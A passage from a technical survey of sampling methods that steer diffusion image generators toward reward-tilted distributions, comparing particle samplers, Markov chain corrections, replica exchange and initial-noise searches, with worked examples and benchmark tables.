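| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Steering, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.557 | 0.871 |
| SDXL | Best of 4 | 0.635 | 1.236 |
| SDXL | Steering, 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.298 |

Picking the best of four independent images gives 80 to 90% of each improvement. Steering adds the rest and takes little extra time. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, four steered particles took 17.4 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for four ordinary images. Guided proposals help more but take longer. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance alone reached an ImageReward score of 0.668 in 20 seconds, steering without gradients reached 0.898 in 8.1 seconds, and the two together reached 1.290 in 55 seconds.

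### Trusting early estimates less

The plug-in estimate is least accurate under heavy noise, which is also when dropping particles based on it does the most harm. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, therefore multiply the estimate by a fraction τ_t, which rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. They call this tempering, and their sampler DAS. The tempered estimate is v̂_t = τ_t r(x̂_0(x_t)), and the weights still telescope to exp(r/α) because τ_0 = 1. The guidance in the proposals uses the same fraction. They also prove that tempering never increases a certain upper bound on the sampling error, which is weaker than proving that it reduces the error itself.

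On two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, DAS covered all the modes of the target and came closer to it than fine-tuning or plain guidance did. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS with 16 particles reached target rewards similar to or higher than those of fine-tuned models, with more varied images and better scores on rewards it hadn't optimised. In an ablation without tempering, even 32 particles gave images with high aesthetic scores but low ImageReward, while 4 or 8 particles with tempering did well on both.

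In another experiment, the methods could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute for it. One version of DAS reached an average aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward of 1.25. SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator, used the same kind of substitute and reached an average aesthetic score of 6.88 and an ImageReward of −0.31.

These results show a good trade-off between reward and variety, but they are little evidence of closeness to p*. Kim and colleagues set α to 0.0001 for PickScore, so scoring 0.01 higher than another image multiplies an image's odds against it by e¹⁰⁰. With such a target, a sampler using sixteen particles is unlikely to be near its large-K limit.

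### Why one run gives near copies

Singhal and colleagues also measured variety among the four images of a single run. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the difference potential, which preserves the target distribution, the average squared distance between the images' CLIP vectors was 0.106 at λ = 10 and 0.221 at λ = 2. Four independent images from the base model averaged 0.295. Some of this loss of variety may occur because the target itself is less varied, but some must come from resampling, because copies of one particle share everything settled before they were copied.

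Even when all the weights are equal, each round of multinomial resampling leaves about 37% of the particles without a copy by chance. After roughly 2K rounds (about 30 for 16 particles), all K particles descend from a single ancestor. Unequal weights speed this up. If the common ancestor was still mostly noise, its descendants can differ in layout, but if the layout was already settled, they differ only in detail. Samplers can lose fewer lineages by resampling at only a few steps, or only when the effective sample size is low.

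Taking several images from one run is therefore not equivalent to taking one image from each of several runs. Suppose that half the base images are photographs and half are watercolours, and that the tilt gives each watercolour ten times the weight of a photograph. The target is then 91% watercolours, but a run with four particles, weighted only at the end, returns a watercolour 84% of the time. Images pooled over many runs would be 84% watercolours whether the user took one or several from each run. But as with importance resampling, only images from separate runs are independent, and those from one run may all be copies of the same watercolour. Statistics pooled over many runs can miss this duplication.

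Wu and colleagues show sample digits from a single run with 64 particles and sample ImageNet birds from four separate runs with 16 particles each.

### Resampling with less luck

*VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the lost variety by replacing multinomial draws with systematic resampling. In the example with four particles, this method lays the expected numbers of copies end to end on a line of length 4, draws one random number U between 0 and 1, and places markers at U, U + 1, U + 2 and U + 3. Each particle gets one copy per marker on its segment. With U = 0.3, the result is A, B, B, D. Particle B can't disappear, because its segment is longer than the gap between markers. On average, 3.2 particles survive, compared with 2.5 under multinomial draws.

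Averages over particles still converge to the correct values as the number of particles, K, grows. With 2,000 particles on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, systematic resampling kept about 1.5 times as many families at each round as multinomial resampling. With equal weights, the ratio would be about 1.6 because systematic resampling would lose no families.

Shekhar and colleagues blame multinomial resampling for the loss of diversity in earlier methods, but this can only be part of the explanation, because Wu and colleagues already used systematic resampling in their experiments and DAS uses another low-variance resampling scheme.

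VASR also can't prevent copying when the weights are very unequal. A particle with 3.9 expected copies out of four, for example, always gets at least three. When Shekhar and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 15, the number of surviving families per round fell from about 1,500 to 1,000 and the images moved much further from the reference images, though raising λ also changes the target.

VASR also doesn't improve the value estimates. For Stable Diffusion, Shekhar and colleagues considered the plug-in rewards too noisy and switched to VASR-MAX, which gives all the spare copies to the particle with the highest estimate and resets the weights. VASR-MAX achieved up to 1.6 times the ImageReward of Feynman–Kac steering on a standard set of prompts, but they acknowledge that it no longer has the guarantee.

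Their own measurements suggest that more accurate value estimates could help. They took 40 partly denoised images and completed each one ten times. The mean reward of each image's completions ranged from −1.0 to −0.2 across the 40 images, while the rewards of completions from the same image had a standard deviation of only 0.14 to 0.20. The partly denoised images therefore differed in expected reward, and a more accurate value estimate could have detected this.

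### Learning from earlier runs

An SMC run discards its rewards once it ends. Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS), by Jain and colleagues, keeps them and uses them to improve the value estimates for later runs. It builds a tree whose nodes are noisy images, each with an estimate v̂ of its soft value. Each iteration starts at the root and moves down, choosing each child with probability proportional to exp(v̂/α). At a node with room for another child, DTS draws one from the base model, denoises it to a finished image and scores that image. It then updates the estimates of all the ancestors with the soft Bellman recursion, averaging over the children found so far.

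For example, suppose α = 1 and a node has two children, each with one finished image below it, with rewards 0 and 2. The sampler chooses the first child 12% of the time. If another run through that child produces an image with reward 3, the child's estimated value rises from 0 to log((1 + e³)/2) ≈ 2.36, and the sampler then chooses it 59% of the time, so the reward of a finished image has corrected a decision made when the image was still very noisy.

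Jain and colleagues prove that, for any bounded reward, the images follow p* as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The maximum number of children per node must also grow, because otherwise the tree could hold only finitely many images. Any actual tree is finite, so repeated draws from it eventually repeat images. Their search version, DTS*, chooses children greedily and so no longer samples from p*. In text-to-image tests, it matched best-of-N selection with up to five times less computation.

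Shekhar and colleagues compared the methods on class-conditional generation, giving each a million denoiser calls. The reward was a classifier's log-probability with λ = 1, so the target was the base model's distribution for the class. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and reference images; lower is better.

| Method | FID, handwritten digits | FID, CIFAR-10 |
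|---|---|---|
| Plug-in gradient guidance | 1.008 | 0.256 |
| TDS | 0.101 | 0.418 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.037 | 0.241 |
| DAS | 0.030 | 0.205 |
| DTS | 0.019 | 0.180 |
| VASR | 0.015 | 0.132 |

TDS had the highest average reward on CIFAR-10 but the worst FID, and its pictures for the class "car" were nearly identical. DTS came close to VASR but took about 66 times as long, because each iteration depends on the earlier ones, so they can't run in parallel.

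### Errors that remain with infinitely many particles

*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) splits the total error into two parts. The particle error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The other part is a bias that does not depend on the number of particles. It has four sources: the starting noise differs slightly from fully noised data, the learned score is imperfect, the sampler takes a finite number of steps, and the potentials may be approximate. Later steps can dampen an early error, but the proof requires, among other things, that the learned score pulls distant points back towards the centre.

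This doesn't contradict the exactness of TDS, because the two results concern different targets. Wu and colleagues tilt the distribution that the network produces with its actual steps, which already includes score error and discretisation, whereas Strasman and colleagues tilt the distribution of the training data. Approximate potentials add no bias if their product is exactly exp(r/α). The simplest version of TDS for filling in missing parts of a picture doesn't quite meet this condition, because its last estimate allows a small mismatch with the known pixels.

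Tilting can greatly enlarge the gap between model and data. Suppose a kind of flawed image makes up 0.1% of the data but 1% of the model's output, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. At α = 1, tilting multiplies the weight of each such image by e⁵ ≈ 148 relative to other images. These images would then make up 13% of the tilted data distribution and 60% of the tilted model distribution. Adding particles to a particle sampler would only bring its output closer to the 60%.

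## Can Markov chain corrections repair a biased sampler?

Particle samplers correct bias by choosing among many partly generated images, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly applies random moves to a single image. The moves leave a chosen distribution π unchanged, meaning that an image that follows π before a move still follows π after it. Under mild conditions, the image's distribution converges to π from any starting image, so the chain can start from the output of any biased sampler.

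The simplest such rule for images is the Langevin update,

x ← x + (h/2) ∇log π(x) + √h z

where h is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the image towards probable regions, and the noise keeps it from settling at a peak. With enough steps, the influence of a bad starting point disappears. But the update leaves π unchanged only in the limit of small h. If π is a Gaussian with variance 1, the chain settles at a variance of 1/(1 − h/4), which is 1.03 at h = 0.1 and 1.33 at h = 1.

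The Metropolis test removes the error that comes from the step size. It treats the result of the update as a proposal x′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, π(x′) k(x | x′) / (π(x) k(x′ | x)))

where k(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x. After a rejection, the image stays where it is for that step. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves. It gives the image a random velocity, follows the path of a ball rolling over the surface −log π for several gradient steps, and then applies a test of the same kind.

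### Products that reverse diffusion does not follow

The tilted distribution is the product of the base density and exp(r/α). Many other ways of controlling a generator also multiply densities. To get a horse on a beach, for example, one can multiply the density of images for "a horse" by the density for "a sandy beach". If q_t¹ and q_t² are these two densities at noise level t, the score of their product is the sum of their scores, which the networks already supply. Over all noise levels, these products form a usable sequence that starts near a Gaussian and ends at the product we want.

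A reverse diffusion sampler with the summed score doesn't follow this sequence, because noising a product differs from multiplying the noised densities, as with guidance. Suppose that q¹ and q² are both Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noising process leaves this Gaussian unchanged, as common ones do (its drift is f_t(x) = −½g_t²x). The product then has variance ½ at every noise level, and the summed score is −2x. The random sampler's step becomes

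x ← x − (3/2) h g_t² x + g_t √h z

which settles at a variance of 1/3. The deterministic sampler shrinks every sample almost to zero. Langevin steps with the same summed score settle at ½, the correct value.

In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) therefore run several Langevin or Hamiltonian steps towards the product at each noise level before lowering the noise. They tested this on two-dimensional densities, on pictures of cubes, and on ImageNet with a classifier. For the cubes, they trained a model to place one cube at a given position, then multiplied five copies of it to place five cubes. The table's first column of numbers gives the error in the samples' variance compared with the true product, and the other columns give the percentage of images that met the condition.

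| Network and sampler | Variance error, 2D | Five cubes placed (%) | ImageNet class correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, reverse diffusion | 0.063 | 57.4 | 18.6 |
| Score, Langevin | 0.026 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Score, Hamiltonian | 0.021 | 62.3 | 89.9 |
| Energy, reverse diffusion | 0.064 | 51.0 | 18.6 |
| Energy, Langevin | 0.027 | 54.8 | 66.3 |
| Energy, Langevin with test | 0.013 | 63.9 | 83.7 |
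| Energy, Hamiltonian | 0.022 | 68.1 | 90.8 |
| Energy, Hamiltonian with test | 0.009 | 72.7 | 94.6 |

In two dimensions, reverse diffusion given as many network evaluations as the chains still had an error of 0.046, so the extra computation explains only part of the gain. The image results show that samples from the chains meet the condition more often, but not that the chains sample the product distribution in the right proportions. The chains could take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and they failed when the two densities did not overlap.

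### What an acceptance test needs

The Metropolis test needs the ratio π(x′)/π(x), but a score network gives only the gradient of log π. In principle, integrating that gradient along a path from x to x′ would give the log of the ratio. But a trained network's output is only approximately the gradient of a function, so the result would depend on the path.

The energy networks in the table avoid this problem. They compute a single number, an estimate of log p_t(x) up to a constant, and get the score by differentiating it. The test then uses only the difference between two such numbers. In the two-dimensional experiment, adding the test at least halved the variance error of both kinds of chain. The derivative requires a second backward pass through the network, which doubles the memory and computation. In a pilot study on ImageNet, the energy network that Du and colleagues chose also made somewhat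 worse images than a score network (an FID of 91.5 against 86.7). Widely used text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX don't compute an energy, so one can run Langevin steps on them but not this test.

### Guidance as one Langevin step per noise level

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that ordinary guidance already contains a Langevin correction, though one with a different target. Write s_y for the score with the prompt and s for the score without it. The guided score at weight w splits into two halves:

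w s_y + (1 − w) s = ½ s_y + ½ [(2w − 1) s_y + (2 − 2w) s]

In the random sampler, the first half is a deterministic denoising step for the prompt. The second half, together with the noise, is a Langevin step towards guidance weight 2w − 1. At w = 7.5, that weight is 14, and the sampler takes only one short Langevin step towards it at each noise level.

In one worked example, all the distributions are Gaussians with the same mean. The variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it, so the intended distribution at weight w has variance 2/(w + 1), which is 0.235 at w = 7.5. The guided random sampler gives a variance of 0.143, close to the 0.133 that the intended distribution would have at weight 14. The deterministic sampler, which takes no Langevin steps, gives 0.011. Sampling the intended distribution at weight w would require many Langevin steps at each noise level, all targeting weight w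 itself.

### Turning the mismatch into weights

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the summed or guided score, calculates how each step departs from the intended sequence of distributions, and puts the difference into particle weights. The example with two identical Gaussians is simple enough that we can derive the weight. A random step of length h changes the samples' variance v by h g_t² (1 − 3v). The variance should stay at its correct value of ½, but this step lowers it by ½ h g_t².

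Now give each particle a weight exp(k h g_t² x²), with k still to find. Multiplying a Gaussian density by this factor changes 1/v to 1/v − 2k h g_t², so for small h the variance rises by 2k h g_t² v². At v = ½ the rise is ½ k h g_t², which cancels the loss if k = 1. The log-weight must therefore grow by g_t² x² per unit of time, giving more weight to particles far from the centre. For any two densities, the rate is

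g_t² ∇log q_t¹ · ∇log q_t²

apart from a term that is the same for every particle. For classifier-free guidance at weight w, it is

½ w(w − 1) g_t² ‖∇log p_t(x | y) − ∇log p_t(x)‖²

Jiang and Ma's formula for the error of deterministic guidance contains the same expression with a minus sign. Both scores are already available, so computing the weight takes no further network calls. With exact scores and short steps, the weighted particles follow the intended sequence of distributions as their number grows, without Langevin steps.

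The weights on SDXL varied so much that even large batches ended up as nearly identical images, so Skreta and colleagues kept one image from each batch of 64. On eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two colours, this method scored 0.27 on GenEval and 0.94 on ImageReward, compared with 0.16 and 0.87 for ordinary guidance. Ordinary guidance used one run per image and a different guidance weight, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction. In a second version, they divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled over only part of the run. This version produced varied images within a batch and an ImageReward of 1.13, but it no longer samples the distribution for which they derived the weights. Their other experiments used Gaussian mixtures, clusters of 13 particles and drug-like molecules.

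### Chains that stay in one mode

If the scores are exact, a Markov chain run at the final noise level converges to the target, given unlimited steps and either a vanishing step size or an acceptance test. With imperfect scores, it converges at best to the distribution those scores describe. The need for unlimited steps is most troublesome when the target has several modes.

If a target has two equally likely Gaussian modes at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, the density halfway between them is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak value. With step size h = 0.1, a Langevin chain needs a few dozen steps to explore the mode it starts in, but a standard estimate of the crossing time gives about three million steps to reach the other one. An acceptance test doesn't speed this up, because it only rejects moves.

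Running the chain at every noise level helps, because heavy noise merges the modes and lets images pass between them. As the noise falls, images between the modes become less probable, and the share of images in each mode stops changing. Suppose that two modes are equally likely before the reward is applied, that the right-hand mode has a reward 2 higher than the left-hand one, and that α = 1. The target then has 88% of its probability on the right. If the sequence introduces the reward only after the modes have separated, half the images remain on the left. Further steps correct the variety within each mode but leave the proportions at 50/50, an error that can't be detected by examining either mode alone.

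Chains on the initial noise can get stuck in the same way. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes chains that place two of four requested objects correctly but can't reach a better layout.

### Exchanging images between noise levels

Replica exchange runs chains at all the noise levels at once and passes images between them. He, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *CREPE*, adapt it to pretrained diffusion models. Their method keeps one image at each level. For two neighbouring levels, call the cleaner image a and the noisier one b. The sampler adds noise to a to make b′ and denoises b to make a′. It then replaces a and b with a′ and b′ with probability

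min(1, exp([v̂_{t−1}(a′) − v̂_t(b)]/α − [v̂_{t−1}(a) − v̂_t(b′)]/α))

where v̂_t is any estimate of the soft value that equals the reward on clean images and zero at pure noise. Each bracket, divided by α, is the log-weight that a particle sampler would give to that denoising step. For example, let α = 1, with estimates of 1.0 for a, 0.6 for b′, 0.5 for b and 0.7 for a′. The old step gained 0.4 and the new one gains 0.2, so the sampler accepts the exchange with probability exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

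The base densities cancel in this formula because noising and exact denoising are reversals of each other, so CREPE can use an acceptance test without an energy network. If the denoising step includes guidance, the test has an extra factor, which the sampler can compute from the Gaussian steps.

At each iteration, the sampler attempts exchanges for every other pair of levels, draws fresh noise at the top and records the image at the bottom. New images therefore keep coming from pure noise, before any mode has been chosen, and the acceptance tests adjust the proportions between modes. As the number of iterations grows, the distribution of the recorded images approaches the target, even if the value estimates are crude. However, poor estimates lower the acceptance rate, and He and colleagues warn that too strong a reward can stop exchanges at some levels.

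Running the Markov chain for N iterations takes as many network evaluations as using N particles in a comparable particle sampler, but the early images reflect the starting state and the user may have to discard them. In a maze problem where the method had to join short paths into a long one, 8.5% of samples from the first 50,000 iterations succeeded, compared with 84.6% of those from iterations 100,000 to 150,000.

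The clearest test of whether a sampler gives each mode the right weight is a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Particle samplers run in batches of 4, 10 or 100 found every mode but gave the modes visibly wrong weights, even after 150,000 samples. One CREPE run of the same length came much closer to the true weights.

He and colleagues lowered the temperature of the learned distribution for small peptides and compared the samples with molecular dynamics simulations. For the largest peptide, the error in the distribution of shapes was 0.009, compared with 0.042 for a particle sampler, but the error in the distribution of energies was higher, at 0.398 compared with 0.087. They suspect that the network's scores were less accurate for this molecule and that repeated iterations amplified the error.

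The image experiments are less informative about exactness. For guidance on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, CREPE was slightly behind Feynman–Kac correctors with 8 samples per run (FID 1.92 against 1.85) and ahead with 512 (1.79 against 1.96). Another experiment tilted ImageNet classes by ImageReward, using five prompts such as "a blue balloon" and α = 0.01. The scores rose during the early iterations and the later images were varied, but He and colleagues had no exact samples for comparison. They also stopped the exchanges halfway through the 64 denoising steps and finished with ordinary guidance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the final images. The method could not produce a closed umbrella, and neither could an exact sampler, because the base model's class contained none.

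*METALICA* (Omidi, Gsponer et al., 2026) uses the same exchanges to find rare protein shapes. Its reward is a penalty on regions the chain has already visited. The penalty grows during the run and pushes the chain elsewhere, and the method then reweights all the samples to recover the base distribution. When the penalty changes, the chain continues from its current state, whereas a particle sampler has to start again from noise. The experiments cover a one-dimensional target, in which one mode is ten million times less likely than the other, and the unfolding of one protein, but no images.

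For the protein, 20,000 ordinary samples contained one unfolded structure. METALICA produced about 680 among 6,000 samples, while a particle sampler with the same penalty rule and number of samples produced none. Omidi and colleagues estimate a free-energy difference of 13.3, so about one structure in 600,000 is unfolded under the base model. At that rate, 20,000 ordinary samples would have only about a 3% chance of including an unfolded structure. The one they found may have been luck, or the estimated frequency may be too low. METALICA clearly reached the rare mode, but the mode's proportion remains uncertain.

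## What does a search over initial noise sample from?

Under a deterministic sampler, the starting noise settles the whole picture, so a search for better pictures can leave the denoising steps alone and work on the noise. Fix a prompt, write z for the starting noise and g for the map from noise to image, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density of z. Now tilt the noise by the reward of the picture it leads to:

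q*(z) = φ(z) exp(r(g(z))/α) / Z

If we draw z from q* and run the unchanged sampler, the image g(z) follows the tilted distribution p* exactly. To prove it, take any bounded function f of an image, such as one that equals 1 for woodcuts and 0 for everything else. Then

E_q*[f(g(z))] = (1/Z) E_φ[f(g(z)) exp(r(g(z))/α)] = (1/Z) E_p[f(x) exp(r(x)/α)] = E_p*[f(x)]

The middle step uses only the fact that g(z) has distribution p when z is Gaussian. Since the equality holds for every f, the two distributions are the same, and Z is the same constant as before.

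The proof does not require g to be invertible. If many noises lead to the same picture, the tilt multiplies all their densities by the same factor. For the lighthouse prompt, the noise space splits into four regions, one for each kind of picture. At α = 1, the probability of the woodcut region rises from 10% to 43%, but the noises inside it keep the same relative densities as under the original Gaussian. The argument also covers a random sampler if z includes all the noise drawn during sampling.

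We can't compute log p for most image models, but log φ(z) is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so working in noise space lets us compute log q* up to a constant. Each evaluation of r(g(z)) requires a full run of the generator, so most of these methods use distilled generators, which reproduce a slower model's pictures in one to four steps.

A noise search can climb to a high-reward point, pick among random draws, or sample from q*. Only sampling from q* gives p*.

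### Climbing to a single point

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, run gradient ascent on z for 50 steps through a one-step generator and return the highest-reward image found on the way. They maximise a weighted sum of four scores (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity) plus a term for the length of z,

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ½‖z‖²

where d is the number of entries in z. SD-Turbo starts from a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The Gaussian density is highest at z = 0, where it is e⁸¹⁹² times its value at length 128. Yet random draws practically never come near zero, because there is so little volume there: the volume of a thin shell of radius ρ grows like ρ^(d−1). Density times volume peaks at √(d − 1), or about 128, and nearly all draws have a length within 2 of that. An optimiser with log φ(z) as its penalty would shrink the noise towards lengths that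 the generator never met in training. K(z) is the log-density of the length itself, so it keeps the noise near 128.

K is still not a KL penalty, because it depends only on the length of each vector and so doesn't measure how spread out the vectors are. A latent whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has length exactly 128, so K is as high there as for a typical random draw. If every run ended at that vector, K would stay near its maximum, but the KL divergence from the Gaussian would be infinite.

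ReNO climbs towards a maximum of the tilted noise's log-density, which is K(z) + r(g(z))/α plus a constant when the noise is described by length and direction. An exact search for the global maximum would return the same noise every time. Eyring and colleagues stop early to avoid the exact optimum, since it may be an adversarial image that exploits the reward models. The result then depends on the starting noise, the step size and the number of steps, and nobody has derived its distribution.

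ReNO worked well as an optimiser. It raised the GenEval score of SD-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.62 in 20 seconds per image, and that of FLUX-schnell from 0.64 to 0.72 in 30 seconds. It also made the images more varied. Across 50 seeds per prompt, their average similarity, measured with features from the vision network DINO, fell from 0.770 to 0.712 for SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 for SDXL-Turbo. Eyring and colleagues suggest that the search gives the noise more structure and moves it away from the mean. Early stopping probably also adds variety, because runs from different starts can end in different places. But Eyring and colleagues did not measure the variety of p* itself, so the increase over the base model is not evidence that ReNO's output distribution is close to p*.

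### Picking the best of n

Selection needs no gradient. Draw n noises, make n images and keep the one with the highest reward. Let F(s) be the probability that a base image has a reward of at most s, and suppose that ties never happen. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and image x wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so the returned image has density

n F(r(x))^(n−1) p(x)

Like the tilt, best-of-n multiplies the base density by an increasing function of the reward, so images with equal rewards keep their base proportions. But its function is a power of F instead of an exponential, and it depends only on how an image's reward ranks among those of base images. Cubing every reward would therefore change the tilt but not best-of-n.

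The two agree in one special case. If rewards never exceed zero and F(s) = exp(s/c), best-of-n is exactly the tilt at temperature c/(n − 1). In general they differ even when their average rewards match, as the lighthouse example happens to show:

| Sampler | Day photo | Night photo | Watercolour | Woodcut | Mean reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.026 | 0.214 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 | 0.59 |
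| Tilt, α = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |

Because rewards tie here, each kind of image's share under best of n is a difference of nth powers of F. Best of four produces fewer images of both the worst and the best kind than the tilted distribution with the same mean reward, and its KL divergence is slightly higher.

For continuous rewards, the divergence of best-of-n from the base model doesn't depend on the reward. The winner's rank u = F(r(x)) has density n u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.93 for n = 50. It grows only logarithmically, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the base model at any practical n. As n grows further, best-of-n concentrates on the single best image, whatever the intended temperature.

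A softmax choice among the n images, which is the importance resampling described earlier, restores the temperature. With w(x) = exp(r(x)/α), the density of the returned image is

p(x) w(x) E[ n / (w(x) + w_2 + … + w_n) ]

where w_2 to w_n are the weights of the other draws. By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n approaches Z, so the density approaches p(x) w(x)/Z, which is p*. With n = 2 and α = 1, the rule amounts to simulating one human vote between two images, according to the reward model's own formula.

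Neither rule can make an image more than n times as likely as it was before selection, because the image must be among the n draws to be selected. At α = 1 the target makes woodcuts 4.27 times as common, so no rule for selecting among four images can match it. At low temperatures the target increases the probability of the best images by a very large factor, and a softmax over a few draws is almost the same as taking the maximum.

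### Markov chains on the noise

A Markov chain can improve on its earlier draws instead of drawing independently until one scores well. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) runs a chain on the starting noise and uses its states as the first particles of a particle sampler. To save computation, the chain scores the network's one-step guess x̂_0(z) instead of the finished image g(z). Scoring this guess would be useless with an exact denoiser, because at pure noise the posterior mean is the average of all images for the prompt, whatever z is. A distilled model's guess does depend on z and already resembles the finished image, and Yoon and colleagues cite these clearer guesses as a reason the method is timely.

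Using the guess doesn't have to bias the final images, because a particle sampler's later weights cancel its early value estimates. The chain draws z from the density proportional to φ(z) exp(r(x̂_0(z))/α), so its samples already include the starting weight. With a long enough chain and enough particles, the images follow the random sampler's output distribution tilted by the reward.

The difficulty is the dimension, which is 65,536 for FLUX. Even with no reward, so that the target is the Gaussian itself, a Langevin proposal of step size h slightly inflates the noise, and the errors add up over all the coordinates. A short calculation puts the average log acceptance ratio at −h³d/32. At h = 0.5 this is −256, so the chain would never move, and acceptance becomes reasonable only near h = 0.08. The remedy is the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal,

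z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ξ

with fresh Gaussian noise ξ. The squares of the two coefficients sum to one, so the proposal preserves the Gaussian exactly in any dimension. The acceptance test then involves only the change in reward. Ψ-Sampler adds a push along the reward gradient to ξ and corrects for it in the test.

Such a chain still moves locally and can stay in one mode. PATHS, by Oh and colleagues, therefore runs four of these chains at temperatures α, 2α, 4α and 8α (or more widely spaced ones) and lets neighbours exchange their noises. If chains i and j run at temperatures T_iα and T_jα, with i the colder, the exchange has acceptance probability

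min(1, exp((1/T_i − 1/T_j)(r_j − r_i)/α))

If the hotter chain's noise has a higher reward than the colder chain's, a proposed exchange between them is always accepted. With α = 0.02, a noise whose reward is 0.02 lower still moves from temperature 2α to α with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. Accepting some of these worse noises keeps the target distribution intact. The chains in PATHS all work on the starting noise, whereas CREPE exchanges images between noise levels.

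Oh and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX.1-schnell with 1,000 reward evaluations per run. PATHS and the other chain methods used half of these evaluations on the chains and half on 20 particles. The two tasks were to generate objects in given boxes and to generate a given number of objects.

| Method | Layout reward | ImageReward, layout | Count error | ImageReward, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
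| TDS | 0.352 | 0.827 | 2.083 | −0.243 |
| DAS | 0.297 | 0.872 | 1.786 | −0.331 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.348 | 0.705 | 2.412 | 0.048 |
| Best of 4 separate chains | 0.363 | 0.826 | 1.613 | 0.095 |
| PATHS | 0.376 | 0.949 | 1.344 | 0.244 |

The exchanges helped most with large counts. For 25 or more objects, they gave an error of 1.73, compared with 2.46 for the best of four separate chains. For smaller counts, Ψ-Sampler had the lower error, 0.64 against 0.96. With an aesthetic reward, PATHS reached 6.98 and Ψ-Sampler 6.97, presumably because that reward has no separate peaks where a chain could get stuck. The two main tasks used only 50 and 60 images per method, and Oh and colleagues did not choose the temperatures on separate prompts.

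They prove that the moves and exchanges leave the chains' joint distribution unchanged. But a real run is short. All 20 particles come from 60 successive states of one cold chain, after 65 discarded steps. If that chain stayed in one mode for those 60 steps, all the particles come from that mode. The comparison includes no measure of diversity that would reveal this.

### Training a network to tilt the noise

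All these searches start again for every image. A network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from q* would do the work once, in training. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a network f that changes z to z + f(z) before the frozen generator runs. Their starting point is the right objective, average reward minus the KL divergence of the new noise from the Gaussian, at α = 1. This divergence also bounds the divergence between the images, because passing two distributions through the same map can't make them easier to tell apart. If z ↦ z + f(z) is invertible, it equals

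E[½‖f(z)‖² + tr J − log|det(I + J)|]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last two terms are expensive, so Eyring and colleagues drop them and penalise only ½‖f(z)‖². They justify this with a bound on the error, d(−log(1 − L) − L), where L < 1 limits how fast f can change. For SANA-Sprint, whose latent has 32,768 entries, the bound is 176 at L = 0.1, when best-of-50 has a total divergence of only 2.93. The error is sure to be small only if L is around 0.01 or less, and the training doesn't enforce any limit.

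The dropped terms penalise contraction. If f completely cancels one direction of the noise, every sample has the same value in that direction. The true divergence is then infinite, but ½‖f(z)‖² averages only ½. If that direction determines the picture's composition, the network can give every picture the same composition with little penalty.

We can also work out what the simplified loss aims for. If f can be any function, the best choice sends each z to the y that maximises

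r(g(y)) − ½‖y − z‖²

Minimizing the simplified loss gives the Wasserstein solution again, but in noise space. If the image is a single number equal to the noise and the reward is −(x − m)², the simplified loss moves the mean as far as the exact tilt does, but leaves a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/3.

The method recovers part of the gain from a search and adds almost no time per image. The table gives GenEval scores, with seconds per image in brackets.

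| Generator | Base | Noise Hypernetwork | Best of 50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2) | 0.57 (0.3) | 0.60 (10) | 0.63 (20) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2) | 0.75 (0.3) | 0.79 (15) | 0.81 (30) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.9) | not given | 0.76 (40) |

Images for the same prompt became slightly less varied. For SANA-Sprint, the DINO similarity between them rose from 0.780 to 0.825, whereas ReNO made the Turbo models' images more varied.

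*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a more flexible approach, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), which trains a small flow model to produce the starting noise and needs only reward values, not gradients. NPO again maximizes E[r(g(z))] − α KL(q, φ), where q is the flow model's distribution, and the optimum is q*.

In each round, the flow model draws several noises for a prompt, the frozen generator turns them into images, and each noise gets an advantage A, which is its image's reward minus the group's average. The method then adds fresh noise to each z to get z_t and trains the flow model's velocity v with a loss that, apart from weighting factors, is

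A ‖v(z_t, t) − u_t‖² + λ_ref ‖v(z_t, t) − v_ref(z_t, t)‖²

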